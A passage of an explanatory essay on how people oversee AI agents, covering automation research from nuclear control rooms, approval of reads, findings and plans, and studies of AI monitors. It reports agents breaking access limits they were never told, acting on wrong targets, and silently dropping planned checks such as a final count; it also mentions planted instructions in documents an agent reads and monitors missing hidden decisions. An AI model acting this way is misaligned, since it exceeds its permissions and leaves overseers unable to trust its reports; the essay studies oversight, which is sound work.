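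Another objection concerns how the researchers measured awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important eight process readings had been, and the researchers counted how often the ratings matched those of plant experts. Wickens and colleagues argue that knowing a valve matters is different from knowing whether it is open. An employee could likewise know that backups are important without knowing whether one exists. Wickens and colleagues also suspect that the ratings partly reflect general knowledge of the plant. This suspicion is less convincing, because the same operators worked in all four conditions, so their general knowledge can't easily explain why scores rose with automation.

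Jamieson and Skraaning respond that nobody has a validated measure of awareness for this kind of work, and that the meta-analysis accepted indirect measures. They are right about the meta-analysis, but their objection is a reason to doubt both findings. The nuclear ratings also came at the end, when a crew might have understood a problem that had confused it 20 minutes earlier.

With more automation, the operators themselves rated their cooperation with the system lower and reported more of the difficulties that come from being out of the loop. Wickens and colleagues say these opinions deserved more weight. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the trade-off makes no prediction about opinions, and that unfamiliar software or a dislike of automation could explain them.

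Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides from 2018, give figures for how strong these effects were. Setting aside stable differences between operators, the degree of automation accounted for 41% of the variation in ratings of cooperation and 20% in ratings of out-of-the-loop difficulty. The figure for awareness was 30%, but it comes from a test for a steady upward trend. The formula that gives the other two figures puts awareness much lower:

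(3 × 2.68) / (3 × 2.68 + 63) ≈ .11

The test statistic for awareness is 2.68, with 3 and 63 degrees of freedom. By this measure, automation affected the operators' complaints more than their awareness. The overall difference in awareness was borderline significant (p = .05), but the trend test gave a clearer result (p = .01).

Eight crews may also be too few to reveal a difference in how people handle failures, as Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge. They added data from two more scenarios in the same series, which by their calculation gave a 94% chance of detecting an effect, and still found no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). This is a good answer to the sample-size objection, but the 94% figure assumes an effect of a particular size, and the analysis could have missed a smaller one.

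Every scenario in the original experiment had a stuck relief valve, which is another weakness the extra data can't fix. A crew that had already seen one was unlikely to be very surprised by the next. The researchers point out that crews still varied a lot in whether and when they thought of the block valve, so the task hadn't become trivial.

Finally, the experiment did not measure routine performance, which is half of the trade-off. This matters less for the claim that people handle failures worse with more automation, which researchers can test by itself. But it isn't entirely clear whether the experiment measured routine performance or performance in a failure. In 2018, Jamieson and Skraaning listed its task performance as routine and left the column for return-to-manual performance empty. In 2020, they presented the same task performance as performance in a failure.

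An earlier experiment of theirs, in a French simulator, measured both. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on failure performance, awareness or workload. But the participants were mostly engineers who worked alone and didn't have to use the procedure system, and the test statistics suggest there were only six of them.

Part of the remaining dispute is over whether the trade-off is universal. Jamieson and Skraaning treat it as a prediction that should hold in any realistic experiment. Its defenders treat it as a tendency that depends on factors such as competing tasks, training and the display. A tendency is easier to defend but less useful to a designer, who needs to know whether the trade-off applies to a particular system.

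In 2019, Gawron collected 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, and more than half involved crews who had lost track of the situation. So experts can lose track, but such a collection can't show how often this happens at each degree of automation, because it leaves out the flights on which nothing went wrong.

Newer evidence on workload supports the meta-analysis slightly better. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) compared two levels of automation in a simulated nuclear emergency procedure and found several medium-sized effects on workload. Workload also tended to be lower than in an earlier study of conventional operation. Wickens and colleagues call it an open question whether the trade-off applies to complex real work, and that still seems right.

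### What counts as an automation failure

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson took up the dispute over the valve and argued that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. Under the narrow definition, only the support system itself can fail, so the stuck valve doesn't count. Under the broad definition, any behaviour that surprises the operator is a failure, so an autopilot would fail whenever a student pilot misunderstood it.

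Wickens's 2020 objection depends on the narrow view of automation failure, but his 2021 slides for the National Academies use a broader one that includes both a stuck hydraulic valve and automation that doesn't perform as people expect.

Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, sets out the categories that he and Jamieson propose instead. They fit the duplicates run fairly well:

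| Category | In a plant or cockpit | In the duplicates run |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | The automation loses power or has a programming error | The agent crashes after 700 deletions |
| Systemic failure | A faulty sensor feeds bad data to automation that otherwise works as designed | The agent reads the three-week-old copy and reasons correctly from it |
| Interaction breakdown | The automation hides what it is doing or gives misleading support | The request mentions "1,200 duplicates" and doesn't show the Kellers |
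| Human or organizational slip | Operators misunderstand the automation or set it up wrongly | The employee assumes that "Needs approval" covers every write |

Skraaning's example of a systemic failure is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed. The automation did what its designers intended, but it became uncontrollable when it received unreliable input. An approval point triggered only by a software error report would miss this kind of failure, because the software is working as designed and reports no error.

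Experiments have mostly ignored systemic failures. Kanaan and Donmez were able to sort 93 studies of driving automation into these categories, and only two used a systemic failure. Skraaning's group has started simulator experiments on such failures. Researchers don't yet know whether people's responses differ by category, so for now the table is more useful for choosing test cases than for predicting what reviewers will miss.

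The categories also don't easily fit an agent that has good data and still decides that Maria and Marta Keller are one person. Nothing has broken, there may be no faulty line of code, and the same model might get it right on a second attempt. For the reviewer, the closest category is misleading support, whatever happened inside the model.

### From control rooms to AI agents

Nuclear crews are trained, know their plant and check each other's work. The employee at the mail-order company may know the customers well but not SQL, and probably reviews the agent alone. So even if Jamieson and Skraaning are right about experts, their result may not apply to approving an agent's work. The students in the laboratory aren't a perfect match for the employee either, because they had no knowledge that the machine lacked.

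Direct evidence on language models is limited. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* (2025), Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue that AI decision aids meant to support people's analysis often automate it, which turns the decision-maker into a passive supervisor. They share this worry with human-factors researchers but did not test it in an experiment. Hossain and colleagues ran an experiment with requests from agents, but they varied what people saw, not how much work the agent did. For now, whether the laboratory findings hold for agents depends largely on how closely agents resemble the older machines.

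Agents are easier to pause than reactors. A reactor goes on losing coolant while the crew works out what has happened, but an agent at an approval point does nothing until someone answers. An employee who has lost track can read the history and look at the table before deciding. Control-room findings about taking over are therefore considerably weaker evidence about agents, because lack of time is a large part of the problem in control rooms. The extra time weakens the evidence about wrong proposals much less, because a reviewer has to suspect something before using it, and the Berlin students who accepted the wrong diagnosis didn't slow down at the readings that contradicted it.

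Many of an agent's actions can also be undone, whereas a pilot can rarely recover from a stall close to the ground. The employee can restore deleted records from a backup but can't recall an email or undo the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger. A missed error does less harm when it can be undone, but someone has to discover it in time. If Marta Keller complains four months later, the backup may be gone, or restoring it may wipe out four months of orders. Reviewers are no more likely to catch an error because it is reversible, so the human-factors findings about attention still apply to reversible actions, but they are a weaker reason to require approval for them.

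Automation bias is more worrying when errors appear in plausible text. When an agent states that two records belong to the same customer, the sentence looks the same whether it is true or false. The closest laboratory equivalents, the wrong diagnosis in the Berlin experiment and the wrong icing display, both misled many people. Fernandes and colleagues add that a procedure system's errors may be especially hard to detect when it wrongly shows what operators expect to see. But the Berlin experiment found no clear difference between aids that did more and aids that did less. We can infer that reviewers will miss plausible errors, but we can be less confident that they will miss more of them when the agent also chooses the action.

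Most experiments present errors at random and at a fixed rate, so participants can learn how often the machine is wrong but not when. At work, people can learn that an agent handles simple duplicates well but makes mistakes with families at one address. This might make an experienced reviewer better than the laboratory results suggest. On the other hand, experiments usually include several failures in one session, and people tend to detect later failures better than the first. A reviewer who sees one bad proposal in a month doesn't get that practice.

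An agent can make dozens of calls while the reviewer reads the first one, so watching it continuously isn't realistic. Making it wait for approval before each call solves this, but at the 39 seconds that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers typically needed with a full log, 100 calls would take 65 minutes. If the agent runs freely between approval points, the reviewer arrives at each one having seen almost none of the work. The reviewer's position is then closer to the out-of-the-loop condition in the experiments than to that of a crew following a procedure step by step, which strengthens the inference about lost awareness.

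The laboratory findings probably apply more strongly to people who supervise several agents. More automation can improve awareness at first because it frees people to take in information, which may be what happened to the nuclear crews. In other experiments, this benefit disappeared when people had a second task. The nuclear crews did handle several problems at once, but all of them concerned the same plant. An employee with five agents has five unrelated jobs to remember and may switch from a customer table to a tax form between two approvals. Cummings and Mitchell found signs that people supervising drones did worse when the machine acted unless they objected, particularly when plans changed often, but they had only three participants at each level of automation. The nuclear result is therefore most relevant to someone who supervises one agent on a familiar task, and the laboratory results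 are a better guide for someone who supervises five.

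## Checking what the agent has found and concluded

During information acquisition and information analysis, the agent has not yet chosen a plan. If it has matched customers on surname and address alone, its list wrongly includes the Kellers, but the database is still intact. A person can step in by approving each read, confirming the agent's conclusions, or using the findings to choose the action themselves.

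### Approving each read

When the agent asks to read a table, the reviewer can catch a wrong source, such as the three-week-old copy, if the request gives the date of the last refresh. The agent hasn't chosen a matching rule yet, so the reviewer can't catch a bad one, and the Kellers would still end up on the list even if the reviewer approved every read correctly.

Most of an agent's reads are harmless. An agent tracing a fault may open dozens of files before it changes one, so asking a person to approve every read could cause approval fatigue before the agent proposes anything risky.

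Some reads cause harm, but requiring approval for them can prevent only some of it. A reviewer can recognize a request to read a confidential table because the request names the source, but can't tell from a request that a document contains planted instructions, since neither the reviewer nor the agent has seen the text. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, the user would have had no obvious reason to stop the agent from reading a vendor's note.

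### Confirming a conclusion or choosing the action

After the analysis, the agent can state its rule that records with the same surname and address belong to the same customer. An employee who knows that whole families shop there can correct the rule in one sentence, and the correction applies to every pair on the list. This takes perhaps a minute or two.

The employee might also find the rule reasonable and not think of families. Seeing some full records would help, but a small random sample can easily miss the problem. If 2% of the pairs are relatives, the chance that ten random pairs include at least one such pair is

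1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ .18

Even 50 pairs would include a wrong one only 64% of the time. Putting the pairs with different first names or dates of birth at the top works much better, because those are the most likely to be wrong.

The wording of the request may also matter. Many of the Berlin students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings that contradicted it, so an employee asked "Is this rule correct?" may quickly say yes. Asking "Can two customers share a surname and an address?" instead makes the employee answer from their own knowledge. This suggestion is inferred from the Berlin results and has not been tested.

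The agent could instead present the pairs and let the employee decide whether to delete, merge or keep them. This takes the most time, though choosing may help the employee stay aware of the state of the work. But choosing doesn't by itself correct the list. Some of the Berlin students who planned their own repairs still followed the wrong diagnosis, and an employee who carefully chooses "merge" for the Kellers still combines the entries of two different people.

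Leaving the choice to a person makes more sense when the findings are sound and the open question is what the person wants. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, describe a coding agent choosing a setting for a classifier. One setting gave 70% accuracy and found all the cases it was looking for, while the other gave 80% and found a third of them. The plan didn't specify which measure mattered more. Working alone, the agent assumed that accuracy did and explained this afterwards. With added review software, it asked first, and the user also chose accuracy. Asking didn't change the priority here, but someone screening for a disease might have answered differently.

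### Finding the assumptions that nobody mentioned

A reviewer can only confirm assumptions that the agent states, and an agent may simply report that it found 3,100 duplicates. Sun and colleagues built a benchmark called AgentMonBench to test whether a monitor, here a second language model that inspects the work, can find consequential choices that the user never saw. It has three parts, each with 100 cases from software engineering:

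- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted about five requirements from each project's documentation. The monitor had to find behaviour in the code that the document no longer covered.
- In SilentSwap, they changed five documented behaviours in each project in ways that the existing tests didn't catch. The monitor had to find the changes.
- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions between programmers and agents, cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor had to name the decision that most needed the user's confirmation and cite the evidence for it.

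FeedbackTrace is the closest to the duplicates run. Eight models served as monitors, first with the raw material and then with the same material organized by a program that groups related evidence and links each piece to its source. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the eight models, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Part | What the score measures | Raw material | Organized evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
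| SpecGAP | Identifying the missing requirements | .12 to .49 | .22 to .56 |
| SilentSwap | Explaining what changed | .13 to .69 | .16 to .73 |
| FeedbackTrace | Naming the decision behind the objection | .26 to .51 | .28 to .52 |
| FeedbackTrace | Citing at least one correct piece of evidence | .34 to .55 | .37 to .61 |

Even with organized evidence, the best monitors cited a correct piece of evidence in only 61 of 100 sessions, although their instructions stated that every session contained a decision worth raising. With the raw material, three of the monitors did worse as sessions got longer, citing correct evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the longest third.

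A monitor that raises too many alerts can itself cause approval fatigue. Sun and colleagues gave three monitors 50 sessions with a decision worth raising and 50 without one. GPT-5.6 Luna, working from the raw material, flagged 90% of the first group and 88% of the second, so its alerts barely distinguished the two. GLM-5.3, working from organized evidence, flagged 54% and 16%. If one session in ten contained such a decision, GLM-5.3 would raise about five correct alerts and 14 false ones per 100 sessions. That number of false alerts might be tolerable, but the monitor would still miss almost half of the decisions.

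The monitors usually had the relevant evidence when they failed, but drew the wrong conclusion from it. In at least 74% of the errors that three monitors made on SpecGAP, the relevant code had been in view. In FeedbackTrace it was always in view, because the monitors received the whole history. Giving a reviewer more of the agent's history is therefore unlikely to be enough.

FeedbackTrace probably leaves out some of the hardest cases, because it includes only decisions that a user noticed and objected to. If nobody at the mail-order company ever misses Marta Keller's record, nobody objects, and the benchmark has no test case. The benchmark also tested only language models as monitors, so its results don't show how many of these decisions a human reviewer would catch, with or without a monitor's help.

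### Agents that ask

An agent can also ask for missing information before it reaches a conclusion. For example, the instruction "Remove the duplicates" doesn't define a duplicate, and the employee may know things about the customers that aren't in any table.

An agent that guesses what a request refers to can act on the wrong object. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old code branches, and varied how clearly the request identified the target. When the request named the exact object, agents that went ahead acted on a wrong one 9.6% of the time. With the vaguest wording, this rose to 75.1%.

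How often agents ask depends heavily on the model and the harness. Across the five combinations Ji and colleagues tested, the share of runs in which agents asked ranged from 1.7% to 44.5%. One model asked about three times as often in one harness as in another. Agents asked more often when the target was unclear, but higher stakes made little difference. They went ahead in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have been contained and in 64.0% when it would have affected a shared or production system. These were mostly small models that are no longer current, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

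Answers to an agent's questions can help a lot. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed details from long tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user who knew the details. On one set of 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47% of tasks without the tool and 78% with it. But on a set of office tasks, the five models tested gained only four to seven percentage points.

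Further questions bring smaller gains. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was very busy, it asked 124 questions over 300 runs, and its average score for partial progress rose by 16.7 points. When they told it that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions, and the rise was 25.6 points. The additional 142 questions raised the score by less than half as much per question.

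The choice of question also matters. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained a small model to ask useful, answerable questions about coding tasks. Its questions led to the same success rate as GPT-5's, 36.8%, with an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. Answerable questions tended to be about things a user can observe rather than the software's internal state. By that standard, the employee can say whether relatives have separate accounts, but probably not what similarity score should count as a match.

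Requiring agents to ask users questions is less promising. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on web tasks that simulated users described in their own words. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions concerned a requirement that the user had left out. When the researchers made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting, its average task completion on these requests went from 43.4% to 42.1%. In the main experiment, most of the lost points came from cases where the agent acted on what the user said but still got something wrong, and a question at the start can't fix those errors.

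Training may help an agent decide when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asked about 85.6% of vague requests and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases. For coding agents, *CONTRA* (2026) instead proposes generating many possible questions and keeping those whose answers would change the program's behaviour. In the duplicates run, that filter would keep a question about families and drop one about the format of the final report.

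In the experiments where users answered questions, the users were language models with access to the missing information. People take time to answer and can tire of questions, so the gains with human users may be smaller.

### Confidential data and other exceptions

The best evidence for treating confidential data differently comes from *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran 48 tasks with 20 combinations of model and harness, leaving out different parts of the request. Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate the effect of answers, they replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the same combination's average result on that task when the request was complete.

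| Missing from the request | Finished the task | Kept to the limits | Did both | Did both if users had answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | n/a |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Limits on access and actions | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents without a clear goal often failed to finish, which the user would notice. Agents without stated limits finished as often as usual but almost always broke a limit. The test is harsh because it holds agents to rules they never received and gives them tools that break those rules. But a real agent is in much the same position when an employee forgets to mention that a table is off limits.

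Questions barely helped because agents seldom asked them. The estimated gain of 3.2 points implies they asked in roughly 4% of these runs (3.2 / 76.5), if the tasks they asked about were of average difficulty. So a company can't rely on an agent to ask whether it may read something, and has to set the limit in the harness. The simplest way is to list the permitted tables and columns at the start and require approval for anything else, which protects confidential data without a request for every read.

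Tight limits can also cause errors. A cautious employee might block the date-of-birth column because it is sensitive, but dates of birth distinguish many relatives from true duplicates. Without them, the agent is more likely to match records by surname and address, so the employee has more reason to check its list.

A read may also need approval when it costs money or puts a heavy load on a live system.

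### When an early check is worth making

Checking findings is most useful when many later actions depend on one conclusion. The matching rule determines what happens to thousands of records, and the employee can correct it early with one sentence. Once the agent has deleted records and sent emails, the employee would have to restore records, find the wrongly contacted customers and apologize to them.

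But the agent will often be right, and then the check only takes up time. It may also cover too much. The list has 3,100 suspects, and the company wants to delete 1,200 of them. An employee who reviews the whole list before seeing a plan spends most of the effort on records that nobody was going to delete. So it can be better to show the findings together with the plan, as long as the request still includes the records and not just a count.

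A separate check is worthwhile if the reviewer knows something the agent can't look up, the display can show the evidence against the agent's conclusion in a minute or two, and a mistake would be hard to notice or undo later. The rule for matching customers meets all three conditions. A coding agent's theory about why a test fails usually doesn't, because the programmer may know no more than the agent, and the agent can try a fix on a copy and rerun the test. But the tests have to cover whatever the agent assumed, and in SilentSwap all 500 altered behaviours passed the existing tests.

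## Approving the plan

An agent that has finished its list of duplicates still has to decide what to do with them. With plan approval, it writes down its intended steps and waits while the employee accepts, edits or rejects them. Suppose it proposes this:

1. Delete the suspected duplicates created on or after 1 March (1,200 records).
2. Back up the customer table.
3. Check how many records remain.
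4. Email the affected customers.

The first two steps are in the wrong order. An employee can see this without knowing any SQL, and swapping the steps takes a few seconds because the agent hasn't deleted anything yet.

A plan with no backup at all is harder to catch because the employee has to notice a missing step. Such gaps are common, at least in coding. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared what coding agents had worked out before writing code with a list of what they should have covered. Claude Code covered 79.7% of the points about where to make a change, 64.5% about how to make it, and only 41.6% about constraints and checks. A checklist may help reviewers. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists eight things a plan should identify before anyone approves it, including a way to roll back or recover.

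Claude Code has a plan mode in which the agent can read and explore but normally can't edit anything until the user approves the plan. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system in which users can edit the plan's steps directly or ask for changes in a message, and must press "Accept Plan" before the agent starts. Users of either system can accept a plan without reading it.

### An experiment with 248 people

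*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared reviewing an agent's plan with reviewing its actions. In a simulation, 248 online participants used an agent for six everyday tasks. They were split into four groups of 60 to 64 people, who reviewed the plan, the actions, both or neither. Those who reviewed the plan could edit it before the agent carried it out, and those who reviewed the actions could approve or change each one.

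The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model. The researchers chose three tasks where the agent's plan was good and three where it was faulty. They rated the plans from 1 to 5 and checked whether the final results were correct.

| Task | Plan quality, original → editable | Trusted the original plan | Correct, reviewed neither | Correct, reviewed actions | Correct, reviewed plan | Correct, reviewed both |
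|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (faulty plan) | 2.0 → 2.3–2.4 | 84% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay off a credit card (faulty plan) | 3.0 → 2.9 | 84% | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair (faulty plan) | 3.0 → 2.7–2.9 | 94% | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms (good plan) | 5.0 → 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights (good plan) | 5.0 → 4.6–4.8 | 86% | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
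| Plan a trip (good plan) | 5.0 → 4.6–4.7 | 81% | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| All six | 3.8 → 3.6–3.7 | 87% | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The trust column combines the two groups that couldn't edit plans. They trusted faulty plans as often as good ones, 87% of the time. One participant found planning hard and mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

Being able to edit a plan didn't make people better at judging it. The researchers measured *calibrated trust*, counting a person as right if they trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one rated lower. All four groups were right about half the time.

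This measure of calibration is rough. The credit card plan had a fault, but the agent working alone still got the right result 78% of the time, so trusting that plan wasn't foolish. The trip plan had the top rating, so people who trusted it counted as well calibrated, but the agent working alone succeeded only 6% of the time because it kept choosing an itinerary that didn't fit the request. The currency task is the clearest case of misplaced trust, because 84% of people trusted a plan that never worked.

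Editing improved the currency plan and significantly worsened four others, including all three good ones. Editing did the most harm on the alarm task, where the original plan was fine but the success rate fell from 95% when people reviewed nothing to 75% when they reviewed only the plan. Participants deleted steps 394 times, more often than they added and split steps combined, and some of those deletions probably removed details the agent needed. Reviewing plans also made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating.

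The currency plan put the two transactions the user wanted in a single step. This agent turned each main step into exactly one action, so one of the transactions never happened. The tutorial explained this rule, but a sensible person could easily read the plan and see nothing wrong. To judge a plan, reviewers need some idea of what the software will do with each step.

### Should people leave the planning to the agent?

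Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, cite this experiment to support their recommendation that many critical systems let the agent plan automatically and have people supervise the execution. They describe human involvement as far more beneficial during execution than during planning.

The data don't support advice that strong. People who reviewed only actions, as the guide recommends, got 53% of results right, compared with 54% for people who reviewed nothing. The group that reviewed both plans and actions did best, at 56%. None of these overall differences is statistically significant. Reviewing actions significantly improved results on only one task, the trip, and more than three quarters of those results were still wrong.

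The recommended arrangement also failed completely on the currency task. People could correct each action they saw, but they couldn't add the one missing from the plan. Across the three tasks with faulty plans, people who reviewed both the plan and the actions were right 47% of the time on average, compared with 38% for those who reviewed only the actions. He and colleagues didn't test that difference, and it may be chance, but it isn't evidence for leaving the planning to the agent.

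He and colleagues draw a milder conclusion, that involvement in execution brings more consistent benefits than involvement in planning. This seems fair for the people they studied, who were editing plans for somebody else's errands, but it is weaker evidence about plan approval in an office. The participants could change a plan but not reject it and ask for another, and they had no special knowledge of the task. The employee at the mail-order company, by contrast, knows the customers and has to deal with the results.

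Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a newer model. The agent's success rates are surely out of date, and a current agent might recover from a clumsy edit that would have made GPT-3.5-turbo fail. People are less likely to have become harder to fool, since newer models write plans that look at least as convincing. If those plans are also right more often, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more chances to make a good plan worse.

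Del Rosario and colleagues have a better argument for fixing a plan in advance, which is that it limits what planted instructions can do. If an agent commits to its steps before it reads any outside data, a malicious note in that data can't add a step, although it can still corrupt the text of an email the agent was already going to send. But the agent in the duplicates run doesn't get this protection, because it reads the customer table before it plans.

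### What a 39% rejection rate means

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to take single actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more, which is plausible. The 39% rejection rate also suggests that not everyone approves plans automatically.

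The 39% rejection rate doesn't show what share of the faulty plans were caught. If 10 of every 100 plans contain a serious fault, the 39 rejections could include all 10 of them, a detection rate of 100%, or none of them, a detection rate of zero. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands did measure detection, but for single actions.

People may reject a sound plan because they prefer a different design or have just remembered something they forgot to ask for. Rejecting a plan is also a natural way to ask for a revision, whereas few people have preferences about the wording of a routine command. The rejection rates for plans and commands would therefore probably differ even if people read both equally carefully.

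In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) recorded what developers ask for when they review plans. Sixteen developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager, using Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They planned one feature in the agent's ordinary plan mode and the other in Waypoint, a tool that displays the plan's assumptions with the evidence for them, its main decisions, and the tests the finished work has to pass. The researchers counted each separate request or comment.

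| What the developers' comments were about | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting or adding to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| How to build the feature | 7 | 6 |
| Clarification or more detail | 14 | 25 |
| Presentation of the plan | 12 | 7 |
| Steering the agent or the session | 8 | 2 |
| Endorsing part of the plan | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 54 | 83 |

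In ordinary plan mode, only 7 of the 54 comments corrected or added to what the software should do, and 12 were about how the plan was presented. If Claude Code's users behave similarly, many of their rejections have little to do with faults. The comparison is loose, because the developers formally rejected only three plans and made most of their requests in ordinary messages.

Rejection rates also vary widely between systems. Felder and colleagues cite HULA, a coding system that requires engineers to approve a plan before it writes code. The engineers approved 82% of the plans. HULA's plans may have been better than Claude Code's, or its engineers may have been less careful, and we can't tell which from the approval rate alone.

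### How people review and edit plans

Developers spent an average of 18.0 minutes reviewing and revising plans with Waypoint, including the time the agent needed for revisions, compared with 8.2 minutes in ordinary plan mode. They felt more in control with Waypoint and were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan by itself. But they did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan, so their extra confidence may have come more from the display than from understanding.

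It is unclear whether the extra review prevented any harm. Felder and colleagues had agents carry out all 32 plans, and every result passed the tests for the requested feature, as did 16 attempts made without a plan. The tasks were clear and fairly small, so plan review had little to improve. The tests also missed some omissions, since one agent skipped the planned web and mobile changes and still passed every test.

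Before building Waypoint, the researchers interviewed ten people who worked with coding agents. Six said they skimmed plans, limited their reading time or just approved them, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. Some expected to catch problems in the finished code. One had got used to pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes", and another thought that reading a section they had skipped would have saved them 30 minutes.

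Some developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) said they worked hard on plans, questioning the agent's design choices and breaking tasks down at the start so that they would have less code to review and repair afterwards. They also found that agents often miss what is obvious to people. An employee reviewing a written plan can add such knowledge, for example that the company never emails customers on a Sunday.

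People pay less attention to a plan when the result is already available. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) observed 12 people using an AI writing assistant that produced a plan and then a draft. Only four read the plan first, while five went mainly to the draft and three used the plan just for reference. If an agent waits for approval before carrying out its plan, people at least have no result to look at instead.

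Better editing tools don't necessarily produce better plans. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 people from an industry research lab, who had to reach the right answer using plans that could contain errors. With basic tools, participants could change single steps by hand or ask for a new version of the whole plan. More advanced tools also let them merge or split steps automatically and ask for changes to one part. The advanced tools made editing easier, but the resulting plans were slightly worse.

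Ten of the 13 participants preferred to check the plan before running it, while three ran it early and used the failures to guide their edits. Running the plan first can be sensible on a copy of the database, where a failed run does no damage. As the sessions went on, participants got tired and began to accept plausible results without checking them.

Revising a plan can also break it. In a separate test on maths problems, He, Kim and colleagues had a language model repair plans with known faults. When the model rewrote the whole plan, the repaired plans led to the right answer 84% of the time. When it saw and rewrote only the selected part, the rate fell to 55%. An employee who asks for a change to one step should therefore look at the whole plan again before approving it.

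Most of this research measures how people experience reviewing plans more than how well they find faults, and people can like reviewing plans but still miss the faults in them. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), a study of 24 people using a spreadsheet agent, found that plan mode improved how they saw their collaboration with the AI. Its findings informed the plan mode in Microsoft Excel.

### When the agent departs from the plan

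Approving a plan protects the database only if the agent then follows it. One developer interviewed by Felder and colleagues barely reviewed finished code because they had already read the plan. This saves time but assumes the code matches the plan.

Agents often don't follow the plans they write. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had agents write a plan and then work with it in view but not enforced. They checked whether each agent carried out all its steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. Depending on the model and the type of task, 12% to 68% of runs passed.

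Agents were much less likely to keep to longer plans. On one set of web tasks, a model called Qwen3.6-35B kept to 32% of plans with four or five steps and 9% of plans with eight to ten. Much of that drop would be expected even if every step were equally reliable. An agent with an 80% chance of carrying out each step in the right order would complete a five-step plan 33% of the time (0.8⁵) and a nine-step plan 13% of the time (0.8⁹). Long plans may therefore need further confirmations along the way. The check was also lenient, since an agent could pass it despite adding an action that wasn't in the plan.

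Departures from a plan aren't always bad. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs in which coding agents had to find a bug, reproduce it with a test, fix it and check the fix. The researchers, not the agents, supplied this plan, and the four models tested are no longer current. Agents often skipped the test that reproduces the bug, and GPT-5 mini did so mostly on easier problems. Agents fixed some bugs only when they had no plan, because when following the plan they wrote a faulty test and then kept failing it.

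On the whole, though, the plan helped, and repeating it every five steps helped further. Agents did worse with a plan that was missing a step than with no plan at all, which is a reason for reviewers to be careful about deleting steps that look unnecessary.

Newer agents depart from plans too. Felder and colleagues checked whether the finished work followed the developers' own requests in the accepted plans. With Waypoint, agents followed 31 of 33 requests. In ordinary plan mode they followed 11 of 18, and six of the seven failures involved planned tests, final checks or delivering the work in small stages. One agent planned a final comparison with every requirement, as the developer had asked, but never did it. The numbers are small and the two sets of requests differed, but the results suggest that an agent is especially likely to drop the steps that check its work, such as the count after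 the deletion in the duplicates run.

Software can enforce parts of the plan the reviewer approved. When Oota and colleagues used programs that held agents to the structure of their plans, the success rate rose from 48% to 92% on simulated household tasks and from 36% to 44% on coding tasks. For the duplicates, the harness could refuse any delete command until a backup had succeeded, so the employee's correction to the order of the steps would hold even if the agent lost track of it.

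An agent can also follow every step of the plan and still get a detail of an action wrong. The missing date filter is an example. The plan states the date correctly, so the employee has nothing to correct. In an experiment by He and colleagues, 235 of 717 runs with a top-rated plan ended in a wrong result, and in about half of those the agent chose the right action but got a detail wrong.

He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action next to each step of the plan. The employee would then see the delete command early, but this helps only if the employee can read SQL and the agent later runs the same command. A limit on the number of rows is simpler, and the employee can use the plan to tighten the earlier cap of 1,500 to exactly 1,200. Neither cap would protect Marta Keller's record, because it is one of the 1,200.

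## Approving individual actions

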